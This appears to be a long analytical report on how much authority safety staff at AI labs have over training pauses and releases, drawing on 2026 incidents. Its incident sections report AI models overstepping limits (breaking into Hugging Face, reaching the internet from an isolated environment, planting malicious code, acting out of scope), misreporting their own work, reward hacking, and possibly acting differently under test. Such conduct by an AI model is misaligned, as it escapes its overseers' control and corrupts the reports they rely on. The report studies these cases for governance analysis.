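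This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened at Thiokol. Under it, the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue in June would first have had to be sure the alarm was false.

Still, the 30-minute rule only lets staff delay work. OpenAI did not say who may restart the work, and "expected" is weaker than "required". The rule also applies only after an alarm, so a researcher who concludes from a month of careful tests that a model is too dangerous to train further cannot use it.

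OpenAI has since widened the monitoring. By the end of October it covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and all employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* also described a September incident in which a model in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

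In November, OpenAI added that it believed developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Together, these changes make the training rules much stricter than they were at the start of the year.

The rules about who decides have changed far less. The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. Much of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI appears not to have published its promised rewrite by December.

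In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a basis for shared industry standards, whose interpretation would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments might play. The proposal gives safety staff no new power until someone decides whose judgement counts.

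### The framework with legal force

OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking its other rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain. This framework covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is a lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework's. But it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

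Safety staff have a modest role in this framework. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "inform" the company's written justification for accepting a risk. That justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which later critics could check. The group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and several executives may propose changes to the rules. The legal department oversees the process, and OpenAI presents important changes to the board's committee "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give the committee a right to refuse them.

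Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI left its strongest commitments out of the document with legal force, including the halt at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes that newer document as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the older Preparedness Framework where its own practices exceed the law. The two accounts are compatible. A safety researcher who thinks the company has broken its promise to halt development could cite the Preparedness Framework, but would have a harder time showing that the company had broken the law.

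### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave its safety officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, greater formal authority than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group had. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, staff compiled a report on a model's abilities, and the officer and the chief executive then decided together whether the evidence was good enough to proceed. The officer's duties included "approving" decisions on training and deployment, so in principle the officer could block a model by withholding approval. The policy did not specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Jared Kaplan, who held the post, was himself an executive, the company's chief science officer and one of its co-founders.

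If the two decided to proceed, they first had to share their decision, the underlying report, and any feedback from inside and outside the company with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to elect a majority of the directors. A researcher's written objection could therefore reach people with the power to replace the chief executive, though the company was not required to record every dissent.

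At Google DeepMind, corporate committees hold the power to block a model's release. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company could make a model generally available only after the appropriate governance body found the safety case "adequate" for each danger threshold the model had reached. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google chooses the committees' members, so the protection these reviews offer depends on whom it appoints.

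Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave a leadership team the decision on whether to release a model. The team could approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Researchers and other reviewers assessed the remaining risk beforehand, so their role was advisory. Meta also said it would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level if the company could not reduce the danger.

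xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on "risk owners", staff with responsibility for a particular danger such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Responsibility for a risk is not the same as a right to stop a release, and xAI did not spell out such a right. None of these three companies' 2025 frameworks included a rule that staff dissent must be recorded and passed to the board.

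The table compares the bodies by their highest formal power. The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions dated above, and later versions may differ.

| Body | Who appoints it | Wording of its role | Highest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | "recommend" | Advise |
| OpenAI: staff answering an alarm | Management | "expected to pause" | Delay a run or test |
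| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Company's board | "approve or reject" | Block |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | "review"; may halt a release | Block a release |
| OpenAI: Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | No role in either framework | Unclear |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Company | "approving" | Block, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic: board | Shareholders and the trust | Receives decisions before they take effect | Block, through its general authority over executives |
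| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Receives decisions before they take effect | Be informed, but elects directors |
| Google DeepMind: governance bodies | Google | Must find a safety case "adequate" | Block |
| Meta: leadership team | Meta | "approve" | Block |
| xAI: risk owners | xAI | Responsible for reducing a risk | Unclear |

No staff body in the table has the middle power, which is to require a written answer. OpenAI's committee can demand reports from leadership, but its members are directors, not staff. A company would give up little by granting staff this power, since executives could still overrule their advisers, and the board would have a record of the disagreement.

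### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

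Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued on safety grounds that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build the most powerful models and the careful ones will have less influence over how the technology develops. This argument is strongest when a competitor really is close behind and less careful, but a company in a race has an obvious interest in believing both.

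Chris Painter of METR, one of the critics, told Time that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that would cause alarm.

The rewrite also changed what safety staff would have to prove. Under the old promise, a researcher could argue that the company had to stop because a model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready. Now she would also have to address how far ahead Anthropic was. Executives usually know more than she does about competitors' plans, so they would have an advantage in that part of the argument.

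OpenAI also has a competition clause, which lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Staff can check whether these conditions are met. The clause applies only after a competitor has released such a model, whereas Anthropic's condition can apply when a competitor is merely close behind.

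Anthropic can still choose to slow down. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A spokesperson told Mills that a delay to a recent model had allowed more time for security work. The delay suggests that Anthropic will sometimes slow down for the sake of caution, but it does not replace the old promise, which staff could have invoked when executives wanted to carry on.

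## What happened when safety findings conflicted with company plans?

In 2024 OpenAI launched a model on schedule although some of its safety staff complained that they had too little time for testing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training or releases because of safety problems, although this apparently hurt them. But no public account of these cases shows safety staff stopping something that executives wanted to continue. Most of the accounts come from the companies, which seldom disclose who raised a concern or who made the final decision.

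### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter later told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

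Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week. A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, conceded that this was "not the best way to do it" but said a week was enough. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the testers found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

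Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week and that the launch date determined the schedule, but they disagree about whether a week was enough time to test properly. Nobody in the article claimed that OpenAI had ignored a dangerous result, and employees had expected the model to pass. They complained that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought. A rushed team can miss a danger and still report a clean result. The fallback plan gave testers some influence over which version OpenAI launched, but under that plan OpenAI would have launched a version either way.

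### Astra: restricted, paused and released

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within three weeks, internal evaluations suggested that Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had planned to keep training Astra and release it.

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research",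 but gave no figures.

Some of this slowdown was public before OpenAI announced the restrictions. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

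The later tests gave OpenAI strong grounds for the Critical rating. Experts set Astra against a well-protected web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's defences and ran commands on the underlying computer. When tested on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and widen access later. The finding delayed the release and changed its terms, but OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to go ahead.

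To support that judgement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models some of the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best kept to people's intentions and limits.

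The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result when it examined whether models would plant malicious code in other people's software without being asked. In simulations, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI's comparison was also a simulation, with safeguards that observed but did not intervene. Astra did much better than Sol on OpenAI's test but completed attacks more than four times as often on the institute's, so whoever chooses the tests can strongly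 influence whether a model looks ready.

The day after the release, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported a different worry among some outside experts, which was that Astra appeared to do less of its thinking in writing and so gave researchers less chance to spot hidden plans.

OpenAI's August and September posts did not name the staff who first raised the concern about Astra or the person who ordered the restrictions. Altman defended the pause publicly. He wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work, and told a journalist that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

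### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put Astra's successor into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal (article summarised in The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*) that the successor did worse than Astra on two safety evaluations. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back.

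Jain described a trade-off behind these results. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. If so, the persistence that made the model more useful may also have made it less safe, and OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage by holding it back. The news came out a day before the company's annual developer conference.

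This is the best-documented case of a safety finding stopping a planned release, because a named manager described the finding and the decision on the record. Jain did not say who made the decision, and the coverage did not identify the two evaluations. News reports said OpenAI had shelved or scrapped the model, but in November the company described the decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) also reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new version. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, because they don't know which tests those were.

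The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, happened eight days before the news about GPT-6.1 and involved a different model. Monitors flagged it quickly, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reported. It isn't clear whether the alarm ranked too low for the 30-minute rule, staff dismissed it at first, or they missed the deadline. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The control speeds up stopping only after someone has decided to stop, and most of the September delay came before that decision.

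### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic interrupted its training twice in 2026 before any of its models caused a public incident. In reinforcement learning, models practise on simulated tasks called "environments" that reward success, and a badly built environment can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

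By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

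That same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took precedence over research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Specialist staff came closer to redirecting a whole company here than in any of the other cases, although Anthropic did not say who approved the transfers.

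On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Days later the AI Security Institute reported another incident involving one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped running its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a detector for escape attempts. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

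Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By then it had probably already paused the riskier environments. Both statements can be true, because the company had suspended some training tasks rather than a whole model's training, but someone who read only the earlier statement could easily have concluded that nothing had stopped.

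Anthropic supported its concern about faulty environments by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to such environments can produce a dangerous model. It doesn't measure how much harm the April freeze prevented, and Anthropic only "suspects" that its quality checks averted worse incidents.

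Anthropic also admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors about faulty environments, which then stayed in training longer than they should have. These mistakes did not require an executive to overrule a scientist, and outsiders would not have known about them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

### What employees told Axios

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that employees had doubts about unreleased models. Sources at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic said the strongest models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

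Both companies replied in general terms that safety work might slow their releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that executives had not answered the charge that they would put profit first. Anthropic came close to answering it when it said it might hold back "even when it costs us."

Mills had two dozen sources, so the account is unlikely to be one person's grievance. But readers don't know how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had run the tests themselves, or whether most of their colleagues agreed. The sources also described a general fear about future releases, so there is no single decision to examine. The GPT-6.1 case lends them some support, since at least one unreleased model had failed OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI held that model back, which counts against the suspicion that companies always put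 profit first. Neither company has announced a general halt.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, quickly responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Six days after the article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more details of the company's six-week training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.

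The Axios article did not cause this delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its public share sale, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out. The same critic complained that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when training began, but he believed the company had moved something because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was partial. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

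### Staff authority, executive judgement or outside pressure?

A company might pause because its staff had the authority to stop the work, because its executives themselves judged the risk too high, or because an incident had brought pressure from customers, investors or governments. The cause can affect whether the company would pause again. Staff with that authority can stop work even when executives disagree, but a pause made under pressure may not happen again once public attention fades.

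Dates help test the third explanation, since a pause that came before any public incident can't have been a response to one. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze both came before any public incident, so they are the best evidence that a company will interrupt training for its own reasons. But that evidence depends on Anthropic's word, and Anthropic described them in August, when it had good reason to show that it had acted early. The November delay is harder to interpret. Amodei denied that an incident prompted it, but by then months of incidents had made safety a public issue for the whole industry, and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

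The case of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests a decision made inside the company, because the model failed tests and OpenAI did not connect it to any incident. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that month, and it is unclear whether it would have applied the same standard under less scrutiny.

The August measures at OpenAI don't show whether outside pressure drove the company's decisions. OpenAI insisted that they were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), yet it described the two-week pause as a step taken after the break-in to strengthen its systems. The restrictions on Astra were more likely to be independent of the break-in, since they followed an evaluation of a model that had not taken part in it. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards at the Critical level, so its executives were partly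 carrying out a rule they had already accepted. Anthropic's summer pause followed its incidents so closely that outside pressure may explain it, but a careful executive would probably have done the same without that pressure.

Distinguishing staff authority from executive judgement is harder still, because it would require a case in which executives wanted to continue and staff stopped them. GPT-4o is the only one of these cases with clear evidence that some staff and their leaders wanted different things, and OpenAI kept the launch date. This suggests that safety staff did not control the schedule in 2024, but it cannot show what OpenAI would have done after an alarming test result.

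Staff can also influence a decision without any authority over it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. If he is right, the executives still made the decision themselves, but they had to take possible resignations into account.

In September, OpenAI proposed that several senior leaders, including the head of safety, should each be able to veto a training run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). If the head of safety vetoed a run that the other leaders wanted to continue, and the company disclosed it, outsiders would finally have a clear example of safety staff's authority.

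### The objections that stay private

These cases are a poor sample of what happens inside the companies. If a researcher objects and her manager fixes the problem, neither has much reason to tell anyone. If the manager overrules her, she may stay silent because she accepts the decision or fears for her job. The public mostly hears about pauses that a company chooses to announce and disputes that angry employees leak.

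Uneven disclosure can make executives seem more or less willing to accept safety objections than they are. Suppose safety staff make 100 serious objections in a year, and executives accept 60 and overrule 40. If the company announces one in ten of the accepted objections and employees leak one in twenty of the overruled ones, the public hears of six accepted and two overruled, so executives seem to accept 75% of objections. If the two disclosure rates were swapped, the public would hear of three accepted and four overruled, and executives would seem to accept 43%, though they accepted 60% in both cases.

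Public cases therefore can't show how often safety staff get their way. Lawsuits can reveal some of the missing information. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice asked for a delay because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may have to hand over internal records in that case, and they could show who objected before those incidents and how the company responded.

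## Where can a researcher take a disagreement, and who controls the researcher's post?

An OpenAI researcher who thinks an executive has made a false safety claim can tell her colleagues, her manager, a compliance team, an anonymous hotline or, less directly, the board. None of them has to find out whether she is right. Executives also control the budgets and jobs of safety staff, and OpenAI closed three teams concerned with safety or the company's mission between May 2024 and February 2026. Even if the board acts on her complaint, its decision may not last. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive after a complaint from the chief scientist, then agreed within five days to take him back.

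### From the meeting room to the board

Suppose the researcher whose AI agent opened forbidden files in three of 1,000 runs hears an executive tell customers that the true rate is only 0.1%. Her result is evidence against his figure but does not disprove it, because at a rate of 0.1% about one in twelve such tests would still produce three or more violations. A test of 10,000 runs would probably settle the disagreement. She would expect about 10 violations if the rate is 0.1% and about 30 if it is 0.3%. If they agreed beforehand to reject his figure at 20 or more violations, they would wrongly reject it in about one in 300 tests if the rate is 0.1%, and wrongly accept it in about one in 45 if the rate is 0.3%.

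She would normally start by arguing her case in a meeting or a company chat channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that ordinary research and launch discussions are often the best place for safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. That is a good reason, and colleagues who hear her argument can also rerun the test. But nobody has to reply to her, and the executive may not be part of the discussion.

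OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice about whether to launch a product, but it is less helpful about the 0.1% figure, which could be wrong however carefully people had discussed it.

Her line manager has a clearer duty, because OpenAI expects managers to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, though it sets no deadline for an answer. The manager may report to the executive who made the claim and depend on him for promotion. Still, a manager with spare computing power could order the 10,000 runs, which hotline staff cannot do.

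The researcher could also try to get her result included in the evidence sent to the Safety Advisory Group. The group would consider it only if the agent's behaviour was relevant to severe harm, and it does not have to respond to individual researchers. The chief executive or his delegate appoints the group's members, so they are not independent if the chief executive made the disputed claim.

A researcher can go to OpenAI's Compliance team at any point, either directly or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the team write back. Compliance reviews safety concerns with "subject matter experts". It may conclude that the right people are already handling the concern, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the researcher when the review has ended, but does not promise a scientific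 answer.

Anonymity also protects a scientist less than it protects someone reporting a theft. OpenAI has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but if only three people ran a test, a complaint about it detailed enough to be useful would narrow the author down to those three.

Anthropic staff can use an outside reporting system, NAVEX, to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the company's safety officer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to a director, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. But the system is for reporting breaches, and a wrong estimate may not count as one. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, which left researchers with one fewer commitment to cite.

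OpenAI's policy gives staff no direct route to the board. Compliance decides whether to send a complaint to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee has become less dependent on the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September.

The three safety employees dismissed in October 2026 still wrote a public letter to the committee. OpenAI replied on X that it agreed with their recommendations and stood by the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The reply came from the company, whose conduct the letter criticised, and not from the directors they had appealed to.

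### Why a misconduct hotline cannot settle a scientific dispute

OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, except in extenuating circumstances.

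It lists no such deadlines for safety concerns, and it states that their review is "not considered a formal investigation". The review is meant to establish whether the right decision-makers have acted on enough information. In the researcher's case, Compliance could find that the executive had the authority to speak to customers and had seen her data, and then properly close the case without anyone learning whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.3%.

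Companies have good reasons not to treat every disputed estimate as possible misconduct. Documents and interviews can show whether someone hid a test result, but interviewing the researcher and the executive about an estimate might show only that each believes their own figures. Staff would also have a reason to avoid giving estimates if an honest error could lead to discipline. The researcher needs someone who can order a new test or ask an independent expert to redo the analysis, and then tell everyone involved the result. OpenAI's policy does not assign that job to anyone.

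It can also be hard to tell which procedure applies. OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct. Before an investigation, the person reporting a breach will often not know whether it was intentional. The same facts could therefore lead to a formal investigation or to a looser review.

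Hotlines are better suited to questions about conduct, such as whether someone deleted results or skipped a required review. For example, if an executive claims that the lawyers have excused a model from review, an investigator can check with the lawyers.

### Published policies and staff trust

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was serious and how much was public relations. The 2024 version was three pages long and mainly covered misconduct. The January 2026 version is 13 pages long and treats safety concerns as a separate category.

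The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company employees, had sent OpenAI criticisms of the policy's first version, and OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new text at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy any frontier developer had published.

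AIWI still found no right of appeal in OpenAI's policy and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It could not tell how independent Compliance was of the legal department and the executives, or whether the experts it consulted came from outside the company. OpenAI also did not commit to reporting how often staff used the system or how their complaints were resolved. AIWI acknowledged that a company may do some of these things without writing them down, but an employee deciding whether to report has only the written policy to rely on.

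Anthropic describes three internal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. The forum seems the natural place for a disagreement about evidence. Anthropic has published its policy for the anonymous channel, but AIWI pointed out that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because unpublished policies cover other misconduct.

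Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had an unpublished one, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. xAI's policy could be good, but a researcher considering a job there cannot compare it with OpenAI's.

Little is known about how much employees know about these systems or trust them, and there appears to be no published survey of the question at frontier developers. In 2026, AIWI and Coventry University opened an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people might raise, how their companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI was still collecting answers in June and does not plan to compare the companies. Because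 participation is voluntary, employees with a grievance may be more likely to answer.

Research on other industries gives some reason for caution about internal hotlines. In a survey by the accounting firm EY of 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories, 54% of those who had used an internal hotline said they had been pressured not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). EY did not describe the pressure. AI researchers may also be harder to intimidate than most employees, because rival companies want to hire them.

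AIWI also cites a finding that people who complained internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal complaints are riskier than external ones, because most people complain internally first. In all six named AI cases that AIWI reviewed, the person had tried internal channels before going outside the company. If those channels had resolved the problem, the public would probably never have heard of the case.

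### Who controls the safety teams

Executives decide how many people to hire for safety work, what to pay them and whom they report to. They also allocate computing power, without which a researcher may be unable to run the test that would prove her point. Standard American employment terms let managers dismiss staff at will, and AIWI warns that promises in an internal policy may not be legally enforceable.

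OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and counts demotion or a loss of responsibilities as retaliation if the complaint was the motive. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A researcher who loses her role when an executive closes her whole team would struggle to show that her complaint was the reason, since colleagues who never complained would have lost their roles too.

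OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over those four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the same amount would make up only 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule, so managers could turn down a request one month without clearly breaking the promise, and outsiders had no figures to check it against.

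Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI dissolved their team within days. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the team told reporters anonymously that it had never received the share it was promised. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, and Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

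The company's explanation has some merit, because safety researchers who work alongside product staff may have more influence on the models that customers use. But they then work for managers with other priorities and have no budget of their own. Leike's complaint about computing power is also credible, since he ran the team and complained under his own name. The complaint does not establish how much computing power the team received, but OpenAI could have settled that by publishing the figure.

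The case against OpenAI is weaker for the AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the members to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. Nothing in his account suggests that executives closed the team to silence him, though they did lose a group that advised them on readiness.

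Rosie Campbell, a former member of that team, testified about OpenAI's safety record at the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her answer is consistent with thinking that OpenAI has become less careful, since it only compares the two companies.

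In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group formed in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and the other members moved elsewhere in the company. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Critics saw it as another sign that groups meant to hold OpenAI to its purpose did not last. The team did not test models, so closing it did not directly reduce the evidence available before a release.

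That same month, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, which is evidence that the company was not simply cutting back on safety. But OpenAI's executives made the appointment and can presumably end it, whereas large banks often require the board's consent to dismiss the chief risk officer.

### The chief scientist's appeal to the board

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, its chief executive. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, sat on the board. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. A complaint about Altman could therefore reach people whose jobs he did not control, although he had some influence over who stayed on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever later testified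 that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he had supported the idea.

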